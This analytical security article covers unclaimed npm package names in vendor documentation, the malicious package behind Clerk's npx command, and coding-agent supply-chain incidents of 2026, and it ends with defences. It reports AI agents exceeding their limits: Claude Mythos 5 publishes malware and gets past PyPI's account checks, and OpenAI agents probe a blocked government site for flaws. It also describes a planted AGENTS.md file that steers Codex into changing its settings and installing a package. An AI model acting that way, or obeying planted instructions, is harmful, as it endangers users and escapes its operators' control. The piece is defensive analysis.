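The problem was also known before coding agents became common. In August 2024 a developer known as alxndrsn showed that an outsider could register a package under the name of a command and have npx run it. npm rejected the report as "consistent with documented expectations", according to SafeDep, a software security company. A year later, two other researchers, Roni Carta and Adnan Khan, presented the attack as "npx confusion" at the DEF CON security conference.

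SafeDep also reports a larger test by Aikido, Eriksen's company, which found 128 unclaimed package names in documentation and recorded 121,000 downloads of them in seven months, or about 135 per name per month. People, build servers, scanners and agents all contribute to such counts, in unknown proportions. But the total is far larger than the few dozen reports in Hertz's test, which suggests that unclaimed names in documentation would be a serious problem even without coding agents.

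The experiment had no human comparison group, so it does not show that agents are more careless than people. The researchers may already have the data for a rough comparison, because their packages recorded a process chain for every install, including any that a person typed. Publishing how many installs came from agents and how many from people would help, though it would not show how many agents or people had seen the commands.

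The best reply is that agents change who can notice the problem. A developer who copies a command at least knows that it will install something, but one who asks an agent for a login system may assume that the agent has checked the packages. The agent relies on the vendor's documentation, and the vendor may not have looked at that file since its software generated it. The developer and the vendor can each reasonably believe that someone else has checked the package name.

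Agents also behave more uniformly than people. Copies of the same agent with the same settings are likely to respond to a wrong command in much the same way, which makes a dead name more predictable for an attacker.

Being no more careless than people is a low standard for coding agents. People skip checking a package's age and publisher because it is tedious, but an agent could do it before every install. Hertz's results suggest that in August 2026 some agents inside companies either skipped this check or did it and installed the packages anyway.

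## The Clerk instruction that led to real malware

During their scan, Hertz and his colleagues found that someone else had already registered one of the names and published code that sent details of each machine it ran on to an unknown recipient. The name came from the documentation of Clerk, a company that sells login software for websites. Clerk is the only company named in reports of the research. Its pages and a record of the malicious package are public, so outsiders can check this case far better than the others.

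### A command with no package of its own

A website built with Clerk's software has to check that visitors have logged in before it shows them private data. Clerk is phasing out a method that made these checks in one central place. Clerk's *Migrate away from Middleware-based auth checks* advises customers to put a check in each page or function instead, and to finish before upgrading to the next major version. Clerk's Bulk Fixer tool inserts most of the checks automatically.

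The Bulk Fixer is part of a package called `@clerk/eslint-plugin`, but the command that starts it has a different name, `clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`. The migration guide and Clerk's reference page for the package both gave this instruction:

`npx clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`

Clerk owned no package by that name on npm. Both pages had an earlier step that installed `@clerk/eslint-plugin`, so a developer who followed the steps in order got the right tool. Anyone at Clerk who tested the command probably had the package installed already, which may be why nobody there noticed the problem.

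The command was in the Markdown copies of the two documentation pages about the Bulk Fixer, but probably not in Clerk's llms.txt file. Fern's *Clerk*, an automated check by a company that sells documentation software, found on 9 September 2026 that the file was an index of 2,488 links. At about 209 characters per link, it had room for little more than titles, addresses and short descriptions. The links that Fern tried led to Markdown copies of the documentation pages. The index is also more than five times the length at which Fern estimates most agents cut a file off, so an agent may have been more likely to find the Bulk Fixer pages through a web search or a link than through llms.txt.

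It might also have looked for them without being asked. The old method prints a deprecation warning when a developer runs the site for testing, and an agent that reads the warning could look up the migration guide.

### How npx resolves a name

The word after `npx` can be the name of a command or the name of a package. npx tries it as a command first. For the line in Clerk's documentation, the steps are:

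1. npx looks for a command called `clerk-next-fix-auth-protection` among those that the project's installed packages provide. npm keeps these in a folder inside the project, `node_modules/.bin`. If the command is there, npx runs it and downloads nothing.
2. If it is not there, npx looks among the packages installed for the whole machine.
3. If that fails too, npx treats the word as a package name. It uses a copy saved from an earlier run or, 三村 notes, fetches the package from the registry. It may ask for confirmation first, though often not when an agent starts it.
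4. npx installs the package in a temporary folder and runs the command that the package provides.

Between the second and third steps, the word changes from the name of a tool that Clerk wrote to a request for whatever anyone had published under that name.

The change makes no difference with many tools. According to ESLint's *Command Line Interface Reference*, `npx eslint` is the usual way to run ESLint, a program that checks JavaScript code for mistakes. The command and the package have the same name and owner, so npx gets the right code either way. A developer used to such commands could easily assume that Clerk's worked the same way.

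The result of running Clerk's original line therefore depended on the machine and the date:

| Where the line runs | While nobody owned the name | After an outsider registered it |
|---|---|---|
| A project with `@clerk/eslint-plugin` installed | Clerk's tool runs | Clerk's tool runs |
| A project or machine without it | npx reports an error | The outsider's package is downloaded and run |

An agent could end up in the situation in the second row in several ordinary ways. It might search the page for the Bulk Fixer and copy only the command under that heading. It might run the command from the wrong folder of a large project, or on a fresh virtual machine that has the project's files but not its packages. Clerk's instructions also add the package as a development dependency, and build machines often skip those to save time.

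Users of pnpm and Yarn, two alternatives to npm, may have been at greater risk. The corrected page also gives the command for both. Their equivalents of npx, `pnpm dlx` and `yarn dlx`, download a package into a temporary folder even if the project already contains the tool. If the earlier page also gave these commands with the bare name, someone who followed every step in order would still have downloaded the outsider's package.

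### What the package did

OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a public database of flaws and malicious code in open-source software, covers two versions of the package, 7.7.7 and 8.8.8. Amazon's security scanner supplied the description. The package contained no working tool, and its main file was missing. It had one script that ran before installation and another that ran after. Both sent the user's account name, the machine's name, the folder where the installation was running and the time, without encryption, to an anonymous address at a service that records incoming web requests.

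The description doesn't mention the scripts taking any passwords or files. But a machine's name often identifies the company that owns it, and a folder's name may identify the project. The publisher could use these names to work out which companies ran the command, then release a new version that stole something. Amazon therefore calls the package a "reconnaissance probe".

Another package that used Clerk's name, `@0xlr/clerk-auth`, sent its operator all of the installing machine's environment variables, including any passwords or access tokens stored there (OSV, *MAL-2026-5385*, 2026). Whoever registered `clerk-next-fix-auth-protection` could have done the same by changing a few lines.

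The package relied on install scripts, which npm 12, released earlier in July, skips by default. If npx applies that default to the packages it fetches, a machine with npm 12 would have downloaded the package but sent nothing. An attacker could get around this by putting the code in the command itself.

On older versions, the installation would probably have sent the details and then ended in an error, because the package had no tool to start. A person might have found that odd, but an agent could have installed `@clerk/eslint-plugin` and tried again successfully.

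### Dates and victims

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 July | A scanner run by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) flags version 8.8.8 at 21:48 UTC and version 7.7.7 seven minutes later |
| 27 July | OpenSSF imports these findings into its public collection of malicious packages |
| 4 August | Amazon's scanner flags both versions |
| 26 August | Hertz's team publishes its research |
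| 1 September | 三村 reports that Clerk has corrected its documentation after a warning |

OSV's record shows when the package was detected, but not when it was published on npm or removed. Scanners of this kind concentrate on new uploads, so the package was probably published on 24 July or shortly before. Amazon's result on 4 August does not prove that the package was still available to download then, because scanners can work from saved copies.

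Nobody has publicly identified a victim. The record includes no download count, and only the person who controlled the receiving address could see which machines had contacted it. The case therefore shows that an outsider was ready to exploit a mistake in a company's documentation, but not that a coding agent at any company installed the malware.

The public record was also little help to Clerk's customers. The package's name exactly matched the command in Clerk's own instructions, so a spelling check would not have caught it. Amazon, however, describes the package as a typosquat of Clerk's software. Anyone who read the record would have learned to avoid a lookalike package, but not that the official documentation could lead to it.

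### Who registered the name

Accounts differ on who registered the name. 三村 writes that a third party had registered it before the researchers came across it, and Tom's Hardware reports that the team found one case where somebody had already used the trick with real malware. Ars Technica also attributes the package to an outsider. But the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group that publishes security guidance, says in a note that the researchers registered the name themselves.

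The three reports that contradict the fourth all rely on what Hertz's team said, so their number counts for less. The malware record is better evidence because OpenSSF and Amazon produced it without the team's help. The researchers' test packages recorded the process chain, but Amazon's list of what the Clerk package sent does not include one. A team trying to show that agents install packages would be unlikely to omit the only detail that could show it, which suggests the Clerk package was not theirs.

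The researchers also had little to gain from falsely claiming that the Clerk package belonged to someone else. They openly described registering other names, and Clerk or npm could have exposed a lie. The Cloud Security Alliance's note most likely confuses the Clerk package with the researchers' test packages. npm could settle the matter from its account records, but the evidence already strongly suggests that the package belonged to a third party.

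That third party may have been a bug bounty hunter rather than a criminal. A bounty hunter would want much the same details, to prove to a company that outside code had run on its machines. The receiving address contained an abbreviation of "dependency confusion" and the package's full name. Including the name is most useful to someone who runs several such packages and needs to tell their reports apart, which suggests a search for unclaimed names across many products. An attacker choosing targets might do the same, and the record doesn't show which it was.

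"Real malware" is still a fair description, because the package collected information from strangers' machines without their consent and hid who was receiving it. But the phrase could suggest stolen passwords or a damaged network, which would be worse than what OSV describes.

### Scoped names and Clerk's correction

The corrected line on Clerk's reference page is:

`npx --package @clerk/eslint-plugin clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`

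The `--package` option specifies which package to use, so the last word now only selects a command inside that package. npx uses the project's own copy if there is one and otherwise downloads Clerk's. The page explains that the option makes the command run from Clerk's package every time. The line now gives the same result in both rows of the first table.

The correction depends on the `@clerk/` at the start of the package's name, which npm calls the scope. Only the npm user or organisation that owns a scope, and the people that owner authorises, can publish packages under it. If Clerk's documentation mistakenly referred to a nonexistent package such as `@clerk/auth-fixer`, the install would fail until Clerk published a package with that name.

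A scope identifies an npm account, not a company. `@0xlr/clerk-auth` has "clerk" in its name, but it belongs to whoever controls the account `0xlr`. To identify Clerk's packages, an agent needs the correct scope, `@clerk`, which it would normally get from Clerk's documentation. Even the correct scope doesn't protect users if an attacker takes over Clerk's account. The corrected line also gives no version number, so on a machine without the package, npx would normally fetch the newest release. Yet the same page advises customers to pin the version because the checking rule is experimental.

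Any copies of the old command in tutorials or agents' instruction files are safe only while no outsider can publish under the bare name. The corrected reference page does not mention the malicious package, so customers whose agents ran the old command in July or August would not learn from the page that they had something to investigate.

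## Schneier's prediction of exploitation, September to December 2026

When Schneier predicted that attackers would exploit unclaimed names, somebody had already published malware under one that appeared in Clerk's instructions, although nobody had identified a victim. Over the next three months, security companies reported several attacks on coding agents and their users. In two of them, attackers steered an agent towards a malicious package, but not through an unclaimed name in documentation. Another attack used a tampered extension for Claude Code and resembled the SolarWinds attack that Schneier had told readers to think of.

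### The SolarWinds attack

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that organisations use to monitor their computer networks. Attackers entered SolarWinds' systems in 2019, and in February 2020 they put a program on the server that builds Orion from its source code. CrowdStrike, a security company that SolarWinds hired to investigate, explained the method in January 2021. The attackers' program waited for a build to start, replaced one source file with a version containing a backdoor, and restored the original when the build ended, so SolarWinds' programmers would have seen nothing unusual in their code. SolarWinds then signed the altered software with its own digital certificate and offered it to customers in routine updates from March 2020.

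In a filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission in December 2020, SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an affected version. Anne Neuberger, a White House security adviser, said in February 2021 that the attackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. SolarWinds estimated in May 2021 that they had used the backdoor to hack fewer than 100 customers. Neuberger's count may include organisations that the attackers entered without using Orion, since the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency found some such cases. On either count, the attackers used the backdoor to break into fewer than 1% of the customers who received it.

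The backdoor stayed idle for up to two weeks, then sent out the name of the customer's internal network, disguised as part of an ordinary address lookup. This let the attackers be selective about their targets. FireEye, another security company, uncovered the operation in December 2020 while investigating a theft from its own network, more than eight months after the first altered update. In April 2021 the US government attributed the attack to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

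### How a claimed package name compares

| | SolarWinds | A claimed package name |
|---|---|---|
| Entry point | The supplier's build server, after a break-in | A public registry, where the attacker registers a free name |
| Trust signal | The supplier's valid digital signature | The name's appearance in the supplier's documentation |
| Reach | Fewer than 18,000 customers | Any machine that runs the command; a few dozen reports in Hertz's test |
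| Choice of victims | The attackers picked a supplier, then about 100 targets among its customers | The attacker can use only names that are already dead, then pick among the machines that respond |
| Chance of detection | Low, because the software came from the real supplier | Higher, because the package is new and anyone can inspect it |

The two attacks are most alike in how an attacker can narrow down the victims. The SolarWinds attackers collected network names from many customers and concentrated on a few. The Clerk package collected account, machine and folder names, which its operator could have used in the same way.

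Claiming a name could also be the first step towards another attack like SolarWinds if an agent runs the package on a build machine that holds release tokens. Golan Myers, a researcher at Bloom Security, describes a similar chain in The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). In his example, an agent on a package maintainer's computer installs a compromised package, and the attacker uses that computer to push malicious code to everyone who depends on the maintainer's work. Myers was explaining a different flaw, but the later steps would be the same however the first package became malicious.

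The comparison is weakest on the signs customers use to decide whether to trust software. An Orion customer who checked an altered update's publisher, version and signature would have found all three correct. A customer who looks up a newly claimed package name will find a recent upload from an account with no visible connection to the vendor. Customers can therefore do much more to protect themselves against claimed names than they could against the Orion updates.

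Claiming a name also takes far less skill than the SolarWinds attack did. Those attackers spent months inside a company before they shipped anything, while registering a package is free and takes minutes. Attacks through claimed names should therefore be more common than attacks like SolarWinds, and most should do less damage. Two closer precedents are Birsan's 2021 test on companies' private package names and polyfill.io, where a web address that many sites relied on began to serve malicious code. Schneier gave the comparison a single sentence and probably chose SolarWinds because it is more famous than either.

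### Schneier's wider argument in 2026

Schneier gave his broader view of AI and hacking in a keynote at the DEF CON security conference on 7 August, nearly three weeks before Hertz's team published its research. The text appeared on his blog in November. In *AI Doesn't Have to Go Rogue to Break the World*, Schneier (2026) distinguishes between people who hack AI systems, people who use AI to hack other systems, and AI systems that hack on their own without malice. He thinks the last two matter more than the first. His September warning is about attacks through unclaimed names, which belong mainly to the first kind because a person takes advantage of the way an agent works.

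The attack fits Schneier's definition of a hack as "Something that a system permits, but is unanticipated and unwanted by the designers." npm lets anyone register an unclaimed package name, and the attacker breaks no technical rule by registering one that appears in someone else's manual.

Most of the essay is about AI systems that reach a goal in a way nobody wanted. In one of Schneier's examples, a researcher tried to teach a robot vacuum cleaner to stop bumping into things, and it learned to drive backwards because it had no sensors at the back. Schneier compares such systems to genies, which grant wishes exactly as worded. People always leave conditions out of a request. Someone asked to fetch a coffee knows not to snatch one from a stranger, but an AI system may not.

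Schneier (2026) applied the idea to the news on 30 September in *I Want Better Reporting on AI Genie Behavior*. He objects to the phrase "going rogue" because it draws attention away from whoever gave the system its task, often an AI company. His main example is a report by the research firm Transluce on OpenAI's agents. Some of them were looking for a figure on government spending on skin medicines in the Australian state of Victoria. When a government statistics site blocked the download, the agents probed the site for security flaws, then fetched the file, which was already public, from a server the agency used for testing. Schneier accepts that AI systems sometimes attack other systems unprompted, but he does not think every unwanted shortcut is a cyberattack.

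He ended that post by saying he was "much more worried about human hackers enhanced with this technology" than about the technology acting alone. This is in tension with the keynote, where he called hacking by AI systems on their own potentially the most destabilising kind and worried that nobody would notice it. The difference may arise because the keynote covers tax codes, financial rules and politics, while the September post is about break-ins to computers. His warning about coding agents is closer to the post, because it depends on a human attacker.

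### Bad documentation and genie behaviour

An agent that runs an install command from a vendor's manual is doing roughly what its user would have done. Its mistake is about who controls the package name. The agents in the Transluce report, by contrast, knew that the Australian site had blocked them and looked for a way around it. Correcting a web page would have kept an agent from installing a stranger's package, but it would not have changed what the agents did at that site.

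Both kinds of failure can start from the name of a package that does not exist. In the Anthropic exercise that accidentally had internet access, Claude Mythos 5 read instructions for a nonexistent Python package and published a malicious one under that name. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, adds that the model noted in its reasoning that publishing real malware would be inappropriate. It continued because it believed it was still in a simulation, and it got around PyPI's email and phone checks to open an account. The package stole credentials from a security company's scanner, which gave access to further systems. An agent that only followed the instructions would have received an error message and perhaps moved on.

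Schneier's point about responsibility applies well to that accident, since Anthropic set the task and was responsible for the network. Responsibility is more divided when an agent installs code through an unclaimed name. A developer who asks for Acme's login system has made a reasonable request. Acme published a name it did not own, the developer's employer decided what the agent could access, and the AI company shipped an agent that installs packages without checking their publishers.

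The AI company still bears a good part of the responsibility. In the same September post, Schneier writes that a trustworthy AI system would have to respect "all sorts of implicit constraints". Someone who asks for Acme's software assumes it will come from Acme, so an agent that installs a stranger's package breaks an unstated constraint.

### What would count as a confirmation

Schneier's phrase "this kind of thing" could be read narrowly or broadly. On the narrow reading, his prediction comes true if an attacker claims a name from a company's documentation, a coding agent at a real organisation installs the malicious package, and harm follows. On the broad reading, any attack that uses a coding agent to bring malicious code into a company counts. The broad reading is easier to satisfy but less interesting, because the attack on the coding assistant Cline had already met it in early 2026.

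The table lists the main reports from the three months after his post. Dates are publication dates, except for the extension, and some of the events began earlier.

| Date in 2026 | Incident or flaw | What the victim trusted | Who installed the code | Bearing on the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 September | Plugin4Shell, a flaw in four coding agents | The reviewed version of a plugin | The agent, in a demonstration | Different weakness |
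| September | Intrusion at a software provider | A coding assistant's recommendation | The developer or the assistant | Supports the broad version |
| 23 September | Malicious releases of MemTensor's packages | An established product | Its users or their agents | Different weakness |
| 13 October | npm Trusted Publishing flaw | A repository name its owner had given up | Researchers, in a test | Closely related weakness |
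| 19 October | Fake Web3 accelerator | An investor's offer | People who accepted it | Different weakness |
| 22 October | Instruction file in a Downloads folder | A file in the agent's working folder | Nobody; security software blocked it | Attempt that fits the broad version |
| 29 October | Tampered Claude Code extension | Anthropic's account in a marketplace | Users and automatic updates | Different weakness, close to SolarWinds |

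### Agents steered towards malicious packages

The intrusion at the software provider did the most damage of any case involving an agent's choice of package. According to Trent, who summarises a September report by the security company Mandiant, an attacker took over a developer's session with an AI coding assistant. The assistant then recommended a malicious package on PyPI. Once installed, the package stole source code, repository secrets and access tokens for the company's GitHub account.

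The attacker used this access to release Shai-Hulud, a worm that copies itself from one software project to another. It spread through about 100 of the company's internal repositories and altered a package the company published, which caused a second infection. This sequence is much like the one in Myers's example.

The case supports Schneier's general worry about agents and supply chains. But the attacker controlled the assistant's session and supplied the recommendation, and so did not need a dead name in anyone's documentation. It is also unclear from Trent's summary whether the assistant or the developer ran the install command. Mandiant reported the intrusion in September, so it may have happened before Schneier's post, in which case it did not fulfill his prediction.

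The agent's role is clearer in the second case, but the case did no known harm. *Markdown Is the New Executable*, a post published on 22 October by the security company Forever Security, describes an instruction file for coding agents found in the Downloads folder of a customer's computer. The file was named AGENTS.md. Codex looks for a file with that name in its working folder and treats it as guidance from the user.

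According to *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), the file was about 13 kilobytes and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. It contained instructions for Codex to change its settings for the whole machine, connect to a tool server the attacker had chosen, and install an npm package called `function-color`. Forever Security's product blocked the package before installation, and npm later removed it.

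The company's researchers then repeated the attack in an isolated environment, usually with a harmless program that opened a calculator. Codex ran the program in more than 90% of attempts. The researchers also wrote a similar file for Claude Code, although nobody had found such a file in the wild. In about half of those tests, Claude Code changed its settings and redirected its connection to the researchers' server, which would expose the user's login token.

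These rates are high enough to take seriously, but they apply only when the agent is already working in the folder and trusts it. The post's title refers to attackers dropping files from the web, but the researchers did not know how the file got onto the customer's computer. It may have come from a website, since they showed that a site can place a file in the Downloads folder without a click. One file on one computer is also too little evidence to tell how common the attack is, and Forever Security sells protection against it.

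This is prompt injection. The attacker used their own package, `function-color`, so they did not need to find a name that a company had left unclaimed.

### Trust in a name that changed hands

The npm flaw that The Hacker News reported in October is the nearest relative of the problem Hertz found. Trusted Publishing, which npm introduced in July 2025, lets a maintainer publish packages without storing a long-lived password or token. Zorz (2026), in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover*, explains how it works and where it failed:

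1. The maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository, and which file of automated instructions in it, may publish the package.
2. When those instructions run, GitHub issues a signed token that identifies the repository. npm exchanges the token for permission to publish, which lasts a few minutes.
3. npm identified the repository by its owner's name and its own name, such as `acme/login`. GitHub's token also contained permanent identification numbers, but npm did not check them.
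4. If the maintainer later renamed or deleted the repository, the old name could become free. Anyone who created a new `acme/login`, with an instruction file of the right name, could publish a new version of the package.

According to The Hacker News, the attack worked only if the listed repository had never published a version of the package to npm. After the first publication, npm tied its permission to the repository's permanent number. Bloom Security still counted more than 1,500 packages open to takeover. Together they had over a million downloads a month, or several hundred each on average, so most were not widely used.

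Unclaimed documentation names and abandoned repository names are unsafe for the same reason. Someone relied on a name to identify its owner, and a stranger could later claim it. The npm flaw was worse for users in one respect, because they would have requested an established package. Checking its age and reputation would not have exposed the attack. The attacker's release would even have carried a valid provenance attestation, a signed record of where the package was built, which would have named the attacker's repository.

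Bloom demonstrated the attack on its own packages. It reported the flaw on 6 June, and GitHub announced a fix on 2 October. A new permission now expires after 48 hours unless the repository publishes something. Myers told Zorz that nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw before the fix.

Adebayo (2026) reports in *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* that Bloom stopped a customer's agent from installing one of the affected packages. An outsider could have taken over any of these packages, but Adebayo gives no sign that anyone had, so the copy the agent requested may have been harmless.

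Bloom's figures on how often agents install packages are more useful. Across dozens of organisations, it found that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and close to 350 on a developer's, not counting the packages those depend on. Adebayo also says agents install two or three a day on developers' machines, which is only 60 to 90 a month. The two figures are consistent if the daily one is per agent, since a developer's machine can run five or more agents. Bloom sells security products, and its customers may not be typical. But if its numbers are roughly right, most of what agents install never appears in the proposed code changes that Twist and Zhang counted.

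*Plugin4Shell*, from another security company, AIR, also describes a takeover. It cites earlier research in which maintainers lost control of 925 agent skills because somebody took over the repositories behind them. AIR counts 134,000 affected agents. It is unclear whether AIR's researchers took over the repositories as a test or caught attackers doing it, so the number is a better measure of how many agents were exposed than of how many were harmed.

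### Altered versions of software people already used

Plugin4Shell concerns plugins, the add-ons that give a coding agent extra tools or instructions. Git, the system developers use to store their code, gives each saved version a long identifier calculated from its contents. After reviewing one version of a plugin, a marketplace can "pin" it by recording its identifier, so that agents install only that version.

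AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI requested the pinned version of a plugin but never checked that they had received it. With the first three, a plugin's owner could create a malicious branch (a separate line of development) and name it after the pinned version's identifier. The agent then fetched that branch and reported a successful install. A slightly different method worked on Gemini CLI. Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically, so a harmless plugin could turn malicious without any action by the user.

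The attack was difficult to start, though AIR writes of "millions of agents" at risk. Constantin (2026) points out in *Plugin4Shell* that the person who swaps the code has to own the plugin's repository. GitHub also refuses branch names that look like identifiers, so for three of the four agents the repository had to be on another hosting service. AIR calls the flaw the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which is hard to reconcile with its own earlier work on skills.

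Trent describes working demonstrations from May but no attack on real users. He says Anthropic and OpenAI had released fixes, Google had retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it, and Microsoft had not fixed Copilot when AIR published its findings on 17 September. An agent that installed a swapped plugin would have been following a correct reference to a plugin with a known owner. The missing check was technical, and a vendor could not have caused or prevented the problem by editing its documentation.

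MemTensor's users received real malware. The company makes MemOS, open-source software that gives language models and agents a memory between sessions. Zanki (2026), in *MemTensor npm and PyPI Packages Compromised in Credential-Stealing Supply Chain Attack*, reported on 23 September that somebody had compromised its npm plugin for the agent OpenClaw and its PyPI package MemoryOS. Both installed programs that stole developers' secrets. Anyone who followed correct instructions to install either package during the attack would have received the malicious code, whether they typed the command or left it to an agent. The attack resembles SolarWinds in that respect, and Hertz's scan could not have found it, because both package names were already claimed.

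Two days earlier, Mascellino (2026) had reported in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* on another compromised npm package, which the security company CloudSEK linked to a campaign called GHAPPIER. The package carried a valid provenance attestation, a record that shows where a package was built but not whether the person controlling that place was honest. The campaign and the flaw that Bloom disclosed in October both involve Trusted Publishing, but this does not establish a connection, because attackers can also abuse the feature by breaking into a repository that is still in use.

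The closest match to SolarWinds came on 29 October. For about 11 hours, the extension marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, offered a tampered version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension. It appeared under Anthropic's official account, and Cursor updates extensions automatically unless users change the setting. Early reports, including Socket's *Cursor Removes Malicious Claude Code 2.1.313 Extension From Its Marketplace* (2026), named one tampered version, and Cursor later reported a second, 2.1.312.

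The code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* lists what the code sent to the attacker, including the computer's name, the user's name and email address, and the names but not the values of environment variables. The code then tried to set up remote access, but on most Windows and Mac computers this failed because it needed administrator rights.

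As with Orion, customers received the code through a familiar update channel, and it began by identifying the machine. But the scale and speed of discovery differed greatly. Cursor said at most 5,000 users were affected, and the attack lasted hours instead of months. An Anthropic employee said that someone had used access to Cursor's marketplace to upload the copy, and that Anthropic's systems were safe. By 2 November neither company had explained how the attacker got that access.

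The product attacked here was a coding agent, but the installation was started by the editor's update system or by a person clicking a button, not by an agent. The incident therefore supports Schneier's choice of SolarWinds as an example more than it supports his claim about agents and untrusted code.

### Packages that people agreed to run

The fake accelerator depended even less on agents' judgement. The Hacker News' *Fake Web3 Accelerator Uses npm Packages to Spread Malware* (2026) describes an operation called Apex Accelerator that posed as an investor in cryptocurrency startups. It approached developers on X, offered them money or free AI credits, and told them to run its "due diligence" tool, an npm package called `@apexacc/cli`. That package and a second one, which posed as a security scanner, installed password-stealing software and backdoors.

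The victims trusted the supposed investor and chose to run the package themselves. The attackers owned the `@apexacc` scope, so the package came from the account its name indicated. SafeDep had described three related packages in July, so the operation also predates Schneier's warning.

AI did play a part in what happened afterwards. Researchers at Elastic Security Labs found that the operators had repackaged a legitimate coding agent so that its requests to a language model passed through servers they controlled. These requests can include a company's source code. Whoever controls the servers might also be able to alter the model's answers, including any install commands.

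### The missing case

None of these incidents involved a coding agent that installed malware through an unclaimed name in a company's documentation. The autumn's main cases therefore included no confirmed example of what Schneier predicted in the narrow sense, although the Clerk package shows that somebody had tried this.

That is only weak evidence that no such attack succeeded. A record of a malicious package seldom includes the page that led people to it, as the Clerk case showed. A victim would need the agent's session log to trace the install back to a web page, and few of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey kept or checked such logs. Three months is also a short time in which to discover an attack. The altered Orion updates went unnoticed for more than eight months in some of the world's best-defended networks.

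Attackers could also use AI to find unclaimed names. Hertz's scan of corporate websites was mostly routine work, which an attacker could hand to an agent. After six months, strangers had registered about 1% of the model-invented package names in Churilov's data. He has no comparable figure for names in documentation, but a sharp rise in either rate would be an early sign that attackers were searching for such names systematically.

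## Measures that stop an agent from installing unreviewed code

An attack through an unclaimed name succeeds only if someone publishes a command that uses the name and a registry lets an outsider claim it. The agent's machine must then download and run the package, and the code must find something worth taking. Defences exist at each step. Software vendors and registries control the early ones, and companies that run agents control the rest.

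TechRadar focuses on the first step and recommends that companies clean up their documentation, because it doubts that agents will soon stop treating documentation as instructions to execute. But a company cannot edit its suppliers' manuals, so it also needs its own defences.

### Checking the names in documentation

A company that publishes installation steps can start by listing every package, domain and subdomain in them, including those in the Markdown copies and llms.txt files that software generates from its pages. Checking only that each package exists would have caught Clerk's mistake before an outsider registered the name in July, but not afterwards. The company should also check that each package was published by the account it expects. For domains, it should check the owner and expiry date, and for subdomains, whether it still controls the site behind the address.

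Running the documented commands is a better test than reading them. If someone at Clerk had run each one in an empty folder on a fresh machine, npx would have reported that `clerk-next-fix-auth-protection` did not exist. The test machine should be isolated, in case a command already runs a stranger's code.

Both checks need repeating because a name can lose its owner while the page stays the same. A script can repeat them daily at almost no cost, but few publishers seem to monitor these files. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) found that none of 110 hosting companies with an llms.txt file signed it or gave it a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents that changes if the file does. Signatures would help against an intruder who edits the file, but not against someone who claims a name listed in it, because that leaves the text unchanged.

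When a publisher finds an unclaimed name, it can remove the command or register the name. Registration also protects people who follow old copies of the command in tutorials and agents' instruction files, which the publisher cannot correct. PyPI's rules allow it to remove empty projects held only for their names, so a placeholder should at least direct people to the right package. A company that renames a package should leave the old one in place with a notice, because anyone can register the name of a project deleted from PyPI.

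Publishers can also write commands that fail safely. Outsiders can't publish under a scoped name such as `@clerk/eslint-plugin`. Publishers can also add `--no` to an npx command, which, according to npm's documentation, makes the command end in an error instead of installing a missing package. Clerk's original line would have been harmless with `--no`.

None of this stops a language model from inventing a package name, or an agent from following somebody else's mistaken tutorial.

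### What registries can do

npm and PyPI already block some names. They could go further by holding back names that many machines request in vain, as Tschacher suggested in 2016. But somebody with a genuine new project may want one of those names, and the registry would have to decide who gets it. An unclaimed name in a manual that few agents read would also attract too few requests to stand out.

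Registries can remove malware under any name, but only after somebody notices it. In Clerk's case, Amazon's finding came 11 days after the first scanner's.

Most of the protections that registries added in 2026 are for packages with an honest owner. Since May, npm has offered staged publishing, which holds each new version in a queue until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor. This applies even to releases that an automated system prepares, according to GitHub's *Staged publishing and new install-time controls for npm* (2026). In July npm began to phase out publishing tokens that skip the second factor, as Gooding (2026) reports in *npm v12 Ships with Install Scripts Off by Default*. PyPI has frozen older releases, according to Trent (2026) in *npm, PyPI, and Registry Changes You Should Actually Use in 2026*. The freeze is meant to stop an attacker from adding a malicious wheel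 to a version that people already trust.

These changes make it harder to take over an established package. They don't stop a person who registers an unclaimed name, because that person is the package's maintainer and can approve the malicious release.

### Approved packages and human review

A company can run its own registry that contains only approved packages and set up every machine to install from it. An agent that requests any other package then gets an error, regardless of what it has read. This is the strongest control against claimed names because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising malware.

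Software for running such a registry has existed for many years, but companies often configure it to fetch missing packages from npm or PyPI automatically, so it doesn't block a package published under a newly claimed name.

The main drawback of an approved list is the time people spend maintaining it. Bloom Security found that agents install close to 350 packages a month on a typical developer's computer. At that rate, a company with 500 developers would have close to 175,000 installs a month. Most would be of packages the company already uses, so the number needing a decision would be much smaller, but a single new package can bring in dozens of dependencies that also need approval. If approval takes days, developers will look for ways around it.

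Approval works better here than in the agent's terminal, where people grant nearly every request. A company can require approval only for packages that none of its projects have used before, which keeps requests rare enough for people to review each one carefully. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, similarly recommends that agents in general work in small steps that people can control and review.

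The reviewer needs to see the package's age, its publisher and the vendor's other packages, which would have been more informative in Clerk's case than the name, since the name matched the official manual exactly. Anyone who saw that the package was two days old and came from an account with no link to Clerk should have asked the company about it. But few reviewers will read the code, and an approved package can turn malicious in a later version.

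GitHub launched an automated alternative in October 2026. Its package firewall checks npm packages against a company's policy before installation and can block known malware and brand-new versions (Zorz, 2026, *GitHub's npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install*). The policy can also cover known security flaws, install scripts and attestations (The Hacker News, 2026, *GitHub Launches npm Firewall to Block Malicious Packages Before Installation*). Some of these criteria offer little protection when an attacker has claimed a package name. A new malicious package has no malware advisory yet, and the GHAPPIER campaign showed that malware can carry a valid attestation. The package's age is a more useful warning sign than either of these.

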